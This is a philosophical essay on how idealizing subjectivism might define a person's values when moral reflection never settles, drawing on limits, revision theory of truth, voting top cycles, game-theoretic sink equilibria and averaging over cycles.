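Anyone who doubts that people revise their views in one of these ways can't count on reflection to reach an equilibrium. But an idealizing subjectivist may not need her whole outlook to settle. If she wants to know whether eating animals is wrong, and her answer stops changing, it may not matter that her views on other questions keep changing. She could count a judgment as her own if there is some stage of reflection after which she always holds it.

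Let *S*ₙ be the set of judgments she accepts at stage *n*. A judgment *J* is eventually stable if there is a number *k* such that *J* is in *S*ₙ for every *n* ≥ *k*. The proposal replaces the missing equilibrium with the set *L* of all eventually stable judgments. If reflection reaches an equilibrium, *L* is the set of judgments she holds there.

For the doctor with the scarce drug, who starts at D and then cycles through A, C and B forever, "the hospital should not sell the drug" is in *L*. Neither "the sickest patients should come first" nor its negation is in *L*, because she accepts the first only at stages 1, 4, 7 and so on, and drops the negation at those same stages. The same is true of the other two positions in the cycle. If she also accepts what her views imply, *L* contains "the hospital should follow A, B or C", but the hospital can't use *L* to choose among them.

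If every stage of a person's reflection is consistent, any finite set of judgments in *L* is consistent too. Someone who holds one judgment from stage 10 onwards and another from stage 25 onwards holds both at stage 25, so the two are consistent. This reasoning fails for infinitely many judgments. Suppose a woman considers future generations one by one, and at stage *n* she accepts, and never gives up, the judgment that generation *n* matters as much as people alive today. At every stage she also thinks that concern must run out somewhere, so some later generation matters less. Then *L* contains "generation *n* matters equally" for every *n*, together with "some generation matters less". These can't all be true, although she was consistent at every stage.

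### Justifications that survive scrutiny

Crispin Wright's *Truth in Ethics* (1995) offers a similar standard as an account of moral truth. Wright calls a statement superassertible if some state of information justifies asserting it and would still do so however that information were enlarged or improved. He thinks superassertibility can serve as truth wherever it makes no sense to suppose that a truth lies beyond human recognition. Jokes are his clearest example, since nothing could be hilarious in a way that no human being could ever appreciate. He suggests that many people would say something similar about morality.

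Wright contrasts superassertibility with the view of the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce, who took truth to be what people would be justified in asserting at the ideal limit of enquiry, once all the relevant information was in. Superassertibility requires only that a justification would last as enquiry continued, so it doesn't depend on reaching a final stage, which Rawls doubted anyone could do.

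Superassertibility is stricter than eventual stability in two ways. A superassertible judgment has to survive every improvement in a person's information, rather than only last along the one trajectory she follows. Suppose a woman would become a lifelong pacifist if she read Tolstoy before a history of the Second World War, and would reject pacifism for good if she read them in the other order. Her view is eventually stable either way. But she has the same information once she has read both books, and it can't justify both pacifism and its denial, so at most one of them is superassertible.

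On Wright's account of moral truth, the justification also has to last. A man might always believe that eating meat is fine, but for a new reason every year, because each December he discovers that the old one was bad. His belief is stable, but none of his justifications lasts. The doctor's rejection of D has a more lasting justification, since selling the drug loses to each of the other positions on need, benefit and fairness, whichever of them she currently holds.

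The positions in her cycle are harder for Wright, because he accepts that "not P" is true exactly when "P" is not true. "The sickest patients should come first" is not superassertible for the doctor, so its negation would have to be true. Wright (1996), in *Response to Commentators*, discusses an objection of this kind by James Van Cleve. A superassertible statement needs a justification, but a state of information may justify neither P nor "not P", so Van Cleve concludes that a statement and its negation can both fail to be superassertible. Wright answers by understanding negation roughly as intuitionist mathematicians do, for whom a proof that P can't be proved is a proof of "not P". He admits that this means changing some ordinary habits of thought.

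If the doctor adopted this rule, knowing that she would never settle on A, B or C would justify her in denying each of them. Since she already rejects D, she would have to deny all four positions, and she could no longer hold that the hospital should follow A, B or C. She might conclude instead that no single policy is required and the hospital may use any of the three. That conclusion is sensible, but it comes from a rule about negation, and she would never have reached it by comparing the four positions.

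Other philosophers have doubted superassertibility on more general grounds. According to Wright (1994), in *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, Timothy Williamson thinks it can serve as truth only for very limited subjects. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that many ways of testing a statement can go wrong even in ideal conditions, and constructs a revised notion that allows for this. Eventual stability has the same weakness. Suppose the doctor has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly favouring the auction each time she reviews her position, and corrects the slip at the next review. Over infinitely many independent reviews, she will slip infinitely often with probability one. Her rejection of the auction is therefore not eventually stable, even though she rejects it about 99.9% of the time. It would be eventually stable if her errors became rare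 fast enough.

Wright doesn't claim that much of morality would pass his test. He allows that moral views might gradually converge as people refine their standards, but says that showing any real tendency towards equilibrium in moral thought "will need a lot of sensitive work".

### Why no stage shows that a judgment is final

Even if a judgment is eventually stable, the person who holds it may never find out. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied machines that answer a yes-or-no question and may then change their answer any finite number of times. The last answer has to be correct, but nothing marks it as the last. In Putnam's notation, a property *P* is a trial and error predicate if there is a computable function *f* such that

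*P*(*x*) is true exactly when lim *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1, and false exactly when lim *f*(*x*, *y*) = 0,

where *y* counts the stages and the limit is the value that *f* keeps from some stage onwards. If we always trust the latest answer, we make only finitely many mistakes, but as Putnam remarks, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer."

Suppose a man accepts the principle that lying is always wrong and checks an endless list of cases for a counterexample. If he finds one, he rejects the principle and knows he is finished. If there is none, his acceptance is final from the beginning, but at every stage there are still cases he hasn't checked. He can change his mind at most once. Putnam calls properties with a fixed limit of this kind *k*-trial predicates, where *k* is the greatest number of changes. Someone who knows her limit can be certain that her answer is final once she has used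 up all her changes, but not before.

Trial and error can answer questions that no ordinary computation can. Putnam proved that it can decide exactly the properties a machine could decide if it could also look up whether any given program ever stops. For someone asking which of her moral views will last, the drawback is that the procedure eventually gives the right answer but doesn't show when it has.

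The mathematician Mark Gold studied similar procedures in the 1960s. In his problem of identification in the limit, a learner sees a growing list of a program's inputs and outputs and, after each new entry, guesses which program produced the list. The learner succeeds if, from some point onwards, it always makes the same correct guess, even if it doesn't know that it has succeeded.

Both Putnam's machines and Gold's successful learners do stop changing their answers. Moral reflection may not, and an observer who wants to know whether it will is in a worse position than they are. Suppose he sees a woman's verdicts on *J* one at a time, and after each one he announces either "stable" or "unstable". He may change his mind as often as he likes, provided that he is right from some stage onwards. We can always construct a sequence of verdicts that defeats him:

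- Whenever his latest announcement is "unstable", her next verdict is to accept *J*.
- Whenever his latest announcement is "stable", her next verdict is the opposite of her last one.

If he eventually settles on "stable", she alternates forever and he is wrong. If he eventually settles on "unstable", she accepts *J* forever and he is also wrong. Otherwise he never settles on an answer. She doesn't have to know about him, since his method is fixed and we could write out the whole sequence in advance.

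He can still describe the answer with one limit inside another. For each stage *m*, he asks whether she will accept *J* at every stage from *m* onwards, and he answers yes until she rejects it, so each answer changes at most once. *J* is eventually stable exactly when the final answers are yes for every sufficiently large *m*. But he would need infinitely many final answers to use this test, and he can't tell which of his yeses are final. Schubert's *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem* (1974) extended Gold's work to repeated limits because a single limit isn't enough to find suitable programs for many kinds of description.

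An observer who knows more about how someone reflects can sometimes tell that a judgment is final. The doctor has only four possible states and a fixed way of revising, so once she returns to A, the observer knows that she will never go back to D. Once the woman whose charitable giving approaches 6% has reached 5.25%, the bound on her further changes guarantees that she will never give up the judgment "I should give at least 4%". Without a finite list of states, a limit on changes or a bound like hers, the standard can be well defined even when there is no way to tell that someone has met it.

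### The limit of the verdicts and the verdict at the limit

What someone would judge "in the limit" may mean either the verdict that her successive verdicts approach or the verdict of an imaginary person who has already reached the limit. These can differ, for reasons that Norton (2012) explains in *Approximation and Idealization* using physics and geometry.

For Norton, an approximation is an inexact description of something. An idealization is a second thing, real or imaginary, whose properties inexactly describe the first. A stone falling through thin air has a speed of roughly *gt* at first, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. That formula is an approximation, while an imaginary stone falling through a vacuum, whose speed is exactly *gt*, is an idealization. We can always turn an idealization into an approximation by keeping only the description it gives,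 for example by forgetting the imaginary stone and keeping the formula. But we can't always turn an approximation into an idealization, and Norton shows why with solid shapes that grow longer without limit. His capsule is a cylinder of radius 1 with rounded ends, and his ellipsoid is a sphere of radius 1 stretched in one direction.

| Growing shape | Its ratio of surface to volume approaches | Shape in the limit | Ratio for that shape |
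|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 2 | infinite cylinder | 2 |
| Sphere | 0 | none | none |
| Ellipsoid | 3π/4, about 2.36 | infinite cylinder | 2 |

The infinite cylinder is a good guide to long capsules but a poor one to long ellipsoids. An infinite sphere doesn't exist, because every point on it would have to be infinitely far from its centre.

All three cases have counterparts in moral reflection. The woman whose giving approaches 6% is like the capsule, since someone who already gave 6% would also say 6% is right. A person who keeps meeting new arguments may be like the sphere. Her opinion of slavery can settle even if nobody could consider every argument. Her verdicts then have a limit, but there is no fully informed advisor to consult.

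For a counterpart of the ellipsoid, suppose someone decides what to do by weighing consequences against promises. Let *w* be the weight she gives to consequences, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to promises. As long as promises have any weight, she keeps finding cases in which they have too much, and she halves it. But if they had none, she would have no reason at all to keep her word to a dying friend. She would find that so repellent that she would go back to relying on promises alone. Her revision step is

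*F*(*w*) = (1 + *w*)/2 for *w* below 1, and *F*(1) = 0.

Starting from 0, she moves to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. After *n* steps the weight on promises is 1/2ⁿ, which is less than one in a million after twenty steps. Her trajectory approaches 1, but a person at 1 would go straight back to 0. There is no equilibrium, since the only solution of *w* = (1 + *w*)/2 is *w* = 1, where the formula doesn't apply.

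A machine that calculated where her views were heading would therefore answer 1, which is a good approximation of all her later views. A machine that simulated her after she had completed the process, and asked what she now thought, would answer 0, which matches none of those views. If *F* were continuous, the two answers would agree, because the limit would be an equilibrium.

Yet an idealizing subjectivist can't simply adopt the first answer. At every stage, the woman believes that promises count for something, so that judgment is in *L*. For any positive number, however small, she also eventually believes that promises count for less than that. No weight satisfies all these judgments, because it would have to be above zero and below every positive number. The limit of her weights is zero, which conflicts with her stable judgment that promises count for something. A weight of one in a million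 usually makes no practical difference. But if breaking her word to her friend would have exactly the same consequences as keeping it, any positive weight means she should keep it, while a weight of zero leaves her free to do either.

Campbell-Moore (2019), in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, faces the same choice with probabilities, and mentions an agent reflecting on her own degrees of belief as a possible application. If the probability of a sentence rises towards 1, Campbell-Moore wants it to equal 1 at the limit, although "less than 1" was correct at every earlier stage. She therefore carries over only closed properties, those that hold of a limit whenever they hold of everything leading up to it. "At least 0.9" is closed, but "less than 1" isn't. The woman's limit is then 1, and she loses her belief that promises count for something. This restriction makes sense if *w* is a measurement,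 where tiny differences are unimportant, but less sense if the woman cares about the difference between a small reason and no reason, as she evidently does.

### Continuing past infinitely many steps

Perhaps reflection shouldn't stop after infinitely many steps. If the woman who accepted one generation after another could look back on the whole process, she would surely notice that she had left none out. She would then give up her belief that some generation matters less. Logicians have a theory of revision that continues in this way, although they developed it to understand truth.

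The revision theory of truth, which Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed independently, starts with the Liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If we suppose that the Liar is not true, then what it claims is correct, so we revise our view and call it true. But then what it claims is incorrect, and we have to revise again. The theory lets this reasoning continue, treating each supposition about which sentences are true as a state and each round of reasoning as a revision step.

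Some sentences need infinitely many steps of revision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, the first sentence in an infinite list is a tautology, and each later one says that the sentence before it is true. If we start by supposing that none of them is true, we come to accept them one at a time. A further sentence, "Every sentence in the list is true", remains false at every finite stage, though it seems it should be true. Logicians therefore add a stage called ω (omega) after all the finite ones, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. At ω, every sentence keeps the value on which it has settled, so all the sentences in the list are true. "Every sentence in the list is true" then becomes true at ω + 1.

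The woman's belief that some generation matters less follows the same course. She holds it at every finite stage and at ω, and gives it up at ω + 1. A judgment can therefore be eventually stable over the finite stages and still be given up later, so whether she ever gives up this belief depends on how far we let reflection run.

The revision step can't determine what happens at ω, because it works from the stage immediately before and ω doesn't have one. For the Liar, which never settles, theorists have proposed different rules:

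| Liar at stages 0, 1, 2, 3, … | At ω: Herzberger | At ω: Gupta in 1982 | At ω: Gupta and Belnap in 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true, … | false | false | either |
| true, false, true, false, … | false | true | either |

At limit stages, Herzberger makes every unsettled sentence false. Gupta at first gave each one the value it had at the start. Gupta and Nuel Belnap later allowed either value, and according to Campbell-Moore, Belnap saw no reason to treat unsettled sentences the same way at every limit stage.

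Suppose the doctor starts at B and cycles through B, A and C forever. Under Herzberger's rule she rejects all three at ω. She also still rejects D, so she has no position to continue from. Under Gupta's original rule she returns to B. Gupta and Belnap's rule lets her accept any combination of the three, including A and C together. Campbell-Moore's strictest rule excludes that combination, because holding exactly one of the three positions is a closed property and she had it at every earlier stage. But the rule doesn't determine which one she holds. If she holds B, she moves to A at ω + 1 and keeps cycling until the next stage with no immediate predecessor, where she needs a limit rule again.

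So on questions that don't settle, the answer comes from the limit rule rather than from her reflection. Suppose her view on eating meat alternates in the same way. Herzberger's rule rejects both "eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat is not wrong" at ω. A machine that forbade only what she judged wrong would let her eat meat, while one that allowed only what she judged not wrong would forbid it. An idealizing subjectivist could use whichever rule the doctor would favour after reflection, but her opinion of the rules might alternate too.

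Gupta and Belnap call a sentence categorically true only if it is stably true in every permitted sequence of revisions, whatever the starting point and whatever happens to unsettled sentences along the way. They therefore don't treat the Liar's value at ω as the truth about it. If we applied a similar test to moral judgments, the doctor would have no answer about A, B and C.

This stricter test also excludes a kind of coincidence. Aladdin Yaqūb, another revision theorist, considered two independent Liar sentences. If they start with the same value, they change value together, and "either both are true or neither is" can become stably true, though nothing connects them. Similarly, a person might alternate forever on whether eating meat is wrong and on whether white lies are wrong, changing both views at the same time. "Either both are wrong or neither is" would eventually be stable, but if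 she had started with one of the two views reversed, "exactly one of them is wrong" would have been stable instead. Yaqūb proposed extra restrictions on what may happen at stages such as ω to exclude such coincidences. Requiring stability from every starting point would exclude them too, but it would also discard any view that depends on her starting point, and an idealizing subjectivist may want to keep such views.

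### What approach, cycles and drift leave in place

The limit is most useful when someone's revisions keep getting closer to it without ever reaching it. The person who keeps halving her extra concern for compatriots gives them less than 5% extra weight from the fifth revision onwards, and a machine could act on that without waiting for her to finish. Some yes-or-no judgments may still alternate. If her view of the right share of income to give swings above and below 5% by ever smaller amounts, she will accept "I should give more than 5%" at every other revision forever. This does little harm where a small difference in the share makes only a small difference to what she does, because the machine can use the limit of 5% itself. It matters more where a small difference decides between two very different actions, or where, as with promises, the person would reject the limit if she reached it.

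In a cycle, only the judgments she holds at every stage are eventually stable. The overreacting woman who switches between giving 2% and 8% always thinks she should give at least 2% and no more than 8%, which gives her some guidance but leaves a wide range. If she cycled between two positions that disagreed about everything, no substantive judgment would be eventually stable.

If someone drifts by answering new questions and never takes an answer back, all her answers count as stable. The limit is much less useful if her answer to the same question keeps drifting. When her position moves through 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, she eventually judges that the right position is above 10 and never gives that judgment up. The same happens for every other number, so no position satisfies all her stable judgments. If she instead keeps adding the square root of 2 and dropping the whole-number part, she returns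 to every part of the range between 0 and 1 infinitely often, so she never settles whether the right position is above or below any given point inside that range.

A person who revises her outlook at random in three or more dimensions will, with probability one, eventually leave each particular outlook for good. Her rejection of each outlook therefore eventually becomes stable, even though she never settles on one.

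## Using the attractor: the set of positions that reflection ends up among

The doctor with the scarce drug never settles on a policy, but after her first step she is always at A (the sickest first), B (the greatest gain in years first) or C (a lottery). Together, those three positions could replace the missing equilibrium. The proposal is to find the smallest set of positions that a person's reflection enters and never leaves, and to accept whatever she accepts at every position in it.

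Suppose a healthy man offers the hospital a large sum for a dose to keep at home. The doctor turns him down at A because he isn't sick, at B because he would probably gain nothing, and at C because only patients go into the draw. The hospital can therefore refuse him, even though the doctor never settles on one of the three positions. But suppose the last dose could go either to a woman of eighty who will die tonight without it and would gain a year at most, or to a man of thirty who is less ill but would gain forty years. At A the doctor gives it to the woman, at B she gives it to the man, and at C she tosses a coin, so the only conclusion she accepts at all three is that one of them should have it.

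Here the attractor gives the same answers as the limit, because she keeps passing through all three positions. But the attractor is less sensitive to mistakes. Because she occasionally slips towards the auction, D, her rejection of it is not eventually stable, even though her considerations only lead her away from D. If we define the attractor by the moves her considerations support and treat the slips as noise, it still consists of A, B and C, and the hospital should not sell the drug.

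The shared judgments must also be consistent if she is consistent at even one position in the set, because she holds all of them there. But eventually stable judgments can contradict each other when there are infinitely many of them.

In some kinds of drift, there is no attractor, or the attractor rules nothing out. Someone who moves through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually stays among the positions from 10 upwards, but she also eventually stays among those from 11 upwards, and there is no smallest such set. If someone instead keeps adding the square root of 2 and dropping the whole-number part, the attractor is the whole range from 0 to 1.

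### Precedents in voting and games

Voting theorists had a similar problem. They generally agree that a candidate who would beat every other in a two-way majority vote should win, but there may be no such candidate. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, explain the usual way of replacing the single winner with a set. A set is dominant if each of its members beats everyone outside it. The set of all candidates is always dominant, so at least one dominant set exists. The smallest is called the top cycle. For the doctor's positions, the top cycle is A, B and C. If there are no ties and she may move to any position that beats her own, her reflection will end up in the top cycle and stay there.

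Choosing a set also avoids a problem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved for rules that always produce a single winner. With three or more candidates, if any of them could win under such a rule, then either the rule is a dictatorship or voters can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Using their own definition of preferring one set to another, Brandt and Lederer prove that, under mild conditions, the top cycle is the only rule based on the margins of two-way votes that never allows such gains. They expect a lottery or a chairperson to pick the final winner from the set. The proposal for moral reflection is more cautious, since it keeps only what the doctor accepts at every position.

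In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Players who don't randomize may have no such equilibrium, or may have one and never reach it. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, therefore map the game by drawing an arrow from each combination of strategies to any other that one player can reach by switching to her best response. A sink equilibrium is a group of combinations in which the arrows lead from each member to every other and none leads out. Every finite game has one, because players who follow the arrows from group to group can't return to a group they have left, and so eventually run out of groups.

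Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, think the search for equilibria gives a wrong picture of games. Under a standard model of learning, players don't always reach a Nash equilibrium, although game theorists often defend the concept by saying that they eventually will. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads and tails with equal probability, and players circle around this point without ever approaching it. Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose that the outcomes of a game are the states to which play keeps returning, even after a small jolt. Every state in Matching Pennies is then an outcome. In a simple coordination game with three equilibria, only two are outcomes, because players reach the third only if they more or less start there.

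*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the case by showing that in some games no learning rule converges to the Nash equilibria from every starting point, on a fairly strict definition of convergence. The result covers only rules that don't involve chance and never move players away from an equilibrium.

### A cycle that covers the whole map

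The set may be so large that there is almost nothing a person would accept at every position in it. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) proved that when voters choose among policies that vary in several dimensions, majority cycles generally extend over the whole space, so a series of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. McKelvey assumes only that preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. To him, the result seems to rule out the top cycle as a useful way to choose.

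An example in which one person weighs three considerations shows how this happens. The doctor now has to decide how much extra to spend on prevention and on clinics in poor districts, with the money coming from intensive care. If each budget is written as (prevention, clinics) in millions, the ideal is (0, 0) for need, (10, 0) for benefit and (0, 10) for fairness. Each consideration favours whichever of two budgets is closer to its ideal, measured by straight-line distance. The doctor changes her budget whenever at least two of the three considerations favour the change.

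| Move | Extra for prevention | Extra for clinics | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | |
| 1 | 3 | −2.9 | need, benefit |
| 2 | −2.9 | −2.9 | need, fairness |
| 3 | 12.8 | 12.8 | benefit, fairness |
| 4 | 12.8 | −12.7 | need, benefit |
| 5 | −12.7 | −12.7 | need, fairness |
| 6 | 22.6 | 22.6 | benefit, fairness |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | all three |

Each move draws a line through two of the ideals and takes the budget almost to its mirror image on the other side. The exact mirror image is as far from both ideals as the present budget is, so stopping slightly short of it brings the budget slightly closer to both. Yet after six moves the budget is much further from all three ideals than it was at the start. Its distance from the ideal for need has grown from 4.2 to 32, and its distance from each of the other two from 7.6 to 25.9. She could go on like this as far as she liked and then return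 to the first budget in one step. She never chooses a budget that is worse by her own majority rule, but the set now includes absurdly large increases and cuts, and the hospital can't use it to rule out either.

The theorem shows that such a path exists, but it doesn't show that anyone would follow it. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, reply that it is much easier to move voting towards the centre than away from it, so plausible sequences of votes will probably end up near the centre. In the table, moving away from the centre takes six carefully chosen moves, while returning takes one move that every consideration favours. But the proposal counts every position in the set equally, however rarely the doctor reaches it. The pull of the centre could help her only if she took into account how often she was at each budget.

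Large cycles also give power to whoever chooses the next comparison. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) considers a finite list of policies and an agenda setter who, for every policy except her favourite, can find another that she and a majority prefer. If she makes each proposal after seeing the previous vote, she always gets her favourite. A machine that chose which arguments to show the doctor, and in what order, could steer the doctor in the same way. Steering wouldn't help the machine if it had to act on what the doctor accepts at every position in the set, because the order of comparisons doesn't change which positions the set contains.

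### A policy that nobody should choose

The attractor can also contain a position that is worse than another in every respect. Suppose the doctor can choose the same three policies as before, *a*, *b* and *c*, or a fourth, *d*, a lottery held a day late, so that a few patients die waiting. From best to worst, the options rank *abcd* by need, *bcda* by benefit and *cdab* by fairness. Option *d* ranks above *a* by benefit because even a late lottery saves more years of life than treating the sickest first.

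| Current position | Positions that beat it |
|---|---|
| *a* | *c*, by 2 to 1; *d*, by 2 to 1 |
| *b* | *a*, by 2 to 1 |
| *c* | *b*, by 2 to 1 |
| *d* | *c*, by 3 to 0; *b*, by 2 to 1 |

If she may move to any position that beats her own, she can go from *a* to *d*, then to *c*, *b* and back to *a*. So the set includes the late lottery, *d*, although all three considerations rank *c* above it. This does more harm than just adding a bad option. She accepts at *a*, *b* and *c* that patients shouldn't die because of a late draw, but she doesn't at *d*, so the proposal no longer includes that judgment.

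Her earlier rule breaks ties in favour of the earlier letter, so she goes from *a* to *c* and never visits *d*. If she favours the later letter instead, she visits *d* on every lap. Game theorists face a similar choice about which moves to map. *Preference graphs* (2025) notes that Goemans and colleagues draw arrows only for best responses, but others use the name "sink equilibria" for maps that include every move that benefits the player making it.

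Brandt and Lederer consider such members the main disadvantage of the top cycle, but a tolerable one. When there are many voters, they are unlikely to all rank one candidate above another, and most real elections have a candidate who beats all the others. This reassurance doesn't apply to the doctor, who has only three considerations. If their rankings were independent and random, all three would put any given pair of options in the same order one time in four.

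Voting over who gets what can also produce very large sets. In *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026), a group votes on how to assign houses, one to each person. Apart from some special cases, the top cycle contains every assignment that is better than some other assignment for at least one person and worse for nobody. Most of these assignments may be poor. For example, an assignment could be in the set even if two people would each prefer the other's house.

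### Trimming the set

The simplest remedy is to remove every option that ranks below another option on every consideration, and then find the top cycle of what remains. Brandt and Lederer mention this version and show that it keeps most of the properties they want. In the doctor's case, it removes *d* and leaves *a*, *b* and *c*.

A stricter remedy is the uncovered set. Miller (2006) explains that *x* covers *y* if *x* beats *y* and also beats everything that *y* beats. The uncovered set contains the options that nothing covers, and a finite list always has at least one. Here *c* covers the late lottery, *d*, because *c* beats *d* and also beats *a*, the only option *d* beats. Nothing covers *a*, *b* or *c*, so those three make up the uncovered set.

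If every consideration ranks *x* above *y*, then *x* covers *y*. Any consideration that ranks *y* above some third option must also rank *x* above it, so *x* beats everything that *y* beats. In the budget example, the three ideals are the corners of a triangle. For any budget outside the triangle, the closest point of the triangle is closer to all three ideals than that budget is, and so covers it. The majority cycle runs over the whole plane, but every uncovered budget lies inside the triangle. The doctor accepts at all of these uncovered budgets that the hospital should cut neither programme and should spend at most 10 million extra on the two together.

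McKelvey (1983), in *Covering, Dominance, and Institution Free Properties of Social Change*, found that the uncovered set is centred on a kind of median of the voters' ideal policies. He also showed that it contains the outcomes expected under three different institutions, including two-candidate elections and cooperation in small committees. These results led him to a more hopeful view of voting. If several ways of organizing reflection likewise led to positions in the same small set, an idealizing subjectivist's choice among them would matter less.

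However, the uncovered set isn't always small. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) shows that when the list of options is long and chance determines which of each pair beats the other, the uncovered set almost always contains the entire list, under a wide range of assumptions about the odds. With fifty options and a fair coin toss for each pair, the chance that *x* covers *y* is ½ × (¾)⁴⁸. Summing over all 2,450 ordered pairs gives about 0.0012, so there is at most about one chance in 800 that the remedy removes anything. A person doesn't compare options by tossing coins, and the budget example shows how much difference structure makes, but she can't assume in advance that her comparisons have enough structure for the remedy to narrow the list.

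Another problem for a subjectivist is that the trimmed set may not be an attractor. If the doctor breaks ties in favour of the later letter, she leaves *a*, *b* and *c* for the late lottery on every lap. Trimming then removes a position to which her reflection keeps returning, so the trimmed set's authority can't come from being where her reflection ends up. Removing *d* is still easy to justify, because all her considerations favour *c* over *d* and she would probably agree that the move to *d* was a mistake. But covering can rest on bare majorities. She might reasonably refuse to give up a position for good just because two considerations out of three were against it, especially if she felt most strongly about the third.

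### Why staying there might not count for anything

Goemans and colleagues give an example in which the sink is far worse than the best outcome. Each of *n* players has one responsible strategy and *n* irresponsible ones. The best outcome, in which all but one of the players act responsibly, is worth *n* to society. But whatever the others do, each player does better for herself with one of her irresponsible strategies. If the players keep switching to their best responses, they end up in a sink that is worth only 1, and they never leave it. With a hundred players, the best outcome is worth a hundred times as much as the sink. Armstrong's lotus-eaters, who pass a local stopping test because none of them wants to wake up, are in much the same position.

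A subjectivist can reply that the result gets its authority from the quality of the revision steps, not from its staying power. Each step is good reflection by the person's own standards, whereas players pursuing a higher payoff aren't reflecting on anything. The same objection applies to equilibria, since a person never leaves an equilibrium either. If the subjectivist can answer it for equilibria by pointing to the quality of the steps, she can give the same answer for attractors.

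This reply is correct but incomplete, because the two cases differ. A person at an equilibrium examines her whole outlook and keeps it, whereas a person in a cycle examines each position and gives it up. The doctor never endorses A, B or C for longer than one step, and at each one she would deny that all three are acceptable. Her reflection supports only the judgments she keeps throughout the cycle, which is a reason for a machine to use those judgments rather than pick any position in the set.

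Even a judgment shared by every position in a cycle can be false if there is an independent fact about the matter. Charles, the pollster who alternated between two false beliefs about Mary's vote, believed at both positions that she wouldn't vote Republican, and that was false too. A moral realist should therefore treat what survives a cycle as a clue at best. An idealizing subjectivist recognizes no such independent fact in ethics, but she should still ask whether a judgment survives because every round of reflection supports it or because the person's way of revising never tests it.

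### More than one attractor

Different starting points can lead to different attractors. Papadimitriou and Piliouras map a small game with two sinks, one a single equilibrium and the other a cycle of four outcomes. Play settles only if it enters the first. Suppose a woman who starts out thinking she should give less than 1% of her income to charity gradually reasons her way down to zero, but from any higher figure she ends up alternating between 2% and 8%. In the second attractor, she always accepts that she should give at least 2%. If we count only what she accepts in both attractors, we can conclude only that she should give no more than 8%.

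Papadimitriou and Piliouras would weight each attractor by the share of starting points that lead to it. If starts are spread evenly from 0% to 10%, the weights are one tenth and nine tenths. This makes sense for someone predicting play who doesn't know where it began. But if the woman starts at 5%, she reaches the second attractor, and the other starts are irrelevant. The weights are more useful when her starting view is uncertain, for example because she says 0.8% one week and 1.2% the next. Even then, they measure how easily she could reach each attractor, not how good it is.

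Yudkowsky discusses a version of this problem for CEV. The programmers must begin with some definition of volition, which the AI uses to find the definition that people would prefer. He writes that different satisfactory starting definitions "may fall into different self-consistent attractors", or may all lead to essentially the same endpoint. He suggests that a CEV could survey the possible starts and endpoints and use extrapolated philosophers' opinions of them to see whether one stands out as best. If several endpoints are satisfactory and each is optimal by its own criterion, he is content with any of them, provided people end up in "a Nice Place to Live".

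The survey might not settle much, because the AI has to extrapolate the philosophers too. If it uses one of the competing definitions to do so, the philosophers may well prefer the endpoint that definition leads to. Yudkowsky's last condition is more useful because it concerns whether an endpoint is good rather than whether it is stable. But applying it requires a standard that doesn't come from the attractor itself, and anyone with such a standard could use it to reject an attractor even when there is only one. Yudkowsky accepts that a great deal will depend on accidents, such as a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, though he would have the AI keep options open where humanity has yet to decide.

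A very small change in the revision step can also abruptly change the list of attractors. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) describes a related account of where play ends up as "brittle" for this reason, and argues for better tools. Suppose that, on average once in a thousand reviews, a photograph of a famine prompts the woman who gives nothing to start cycling between giving 2% and 8%, and that she never goes back to giving nothing. Giving nothing is then no longer an attractor, so the proposal excludes it completely, even though she may hold that view for the first thousand rounds of her reflection.

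## Averaging over a cycle

A cycle average weights each position by how long a person spends there, while the attractor treats every position in the cycle alike. The average also gives a definite answer when the positions have little in common, because any list of numbers has an average.

Let *q*(*s*) be a quantity that depends on a person's state, such as the percentage of her income she thinks she should give away. Her running average after *n* stages is

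*a*ₙ = (*q*(*s*₀) + *q*(*s*₁) + … + *q*(*s*ₙ₋₁)) / *n*,

and her time average is the number that *a*ₙ approaches as *n* grows. In a cycle it always exists, and it equals the average over one lap. Anything that happened before the cycle stops mattering. If a woman thinks for a thousand rounds that she should give nothing and then alternates forever between 2% and 8%, her running average is 4.995% after a million rounds and approaches 5%.

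Suppose a woman on a town council is deciding how much of an underground water reserve to leave for future people. She cycles through three positions, spending one stage on each:

- A: leave 0.9 of the water.
- B: leave 0.3 and give the rest to farms.
- C: leave 0.3 and give the rest to households.

Her average is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5. She never thinks 0.5 is right, since she considers it too little at A and too much at B and C.

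### A compromise, a lottery or a bargain

The council could leave half the water. If she always prefers amounts closer to her current figure, this compromise has some merit, because she would rather leave 0.5 than 0.3 at A, and 0.5 than 0.9 at B and C. But suppose seawater will ruin whatever remains unless the council leaves at least 0.8. Leaving 0.5 then gives future people nothing they can drink and gives present people less than B or C would, so even at A she should prefer leaving 0.3.

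Averaging can still give a reasonable result when a cycle includes extreme positions. When the doctor revised her hospital's budget by majority rule, she went through seven budgets, some with absurdly large increases and cuts. Their average is quite sensible, with an extra 5.5 million for prevention and an extra 1.0 million for clinics. However, after her second move she could also have returned to the first budget, since benefit and fairness both favour it. That shorter cycle averages an extra 1.0 million for prevention and a cut of 0.9 million for clinics. All three of her considerations favour not cutting the clinics at all, so the average can be a bad budget by every standard she has.

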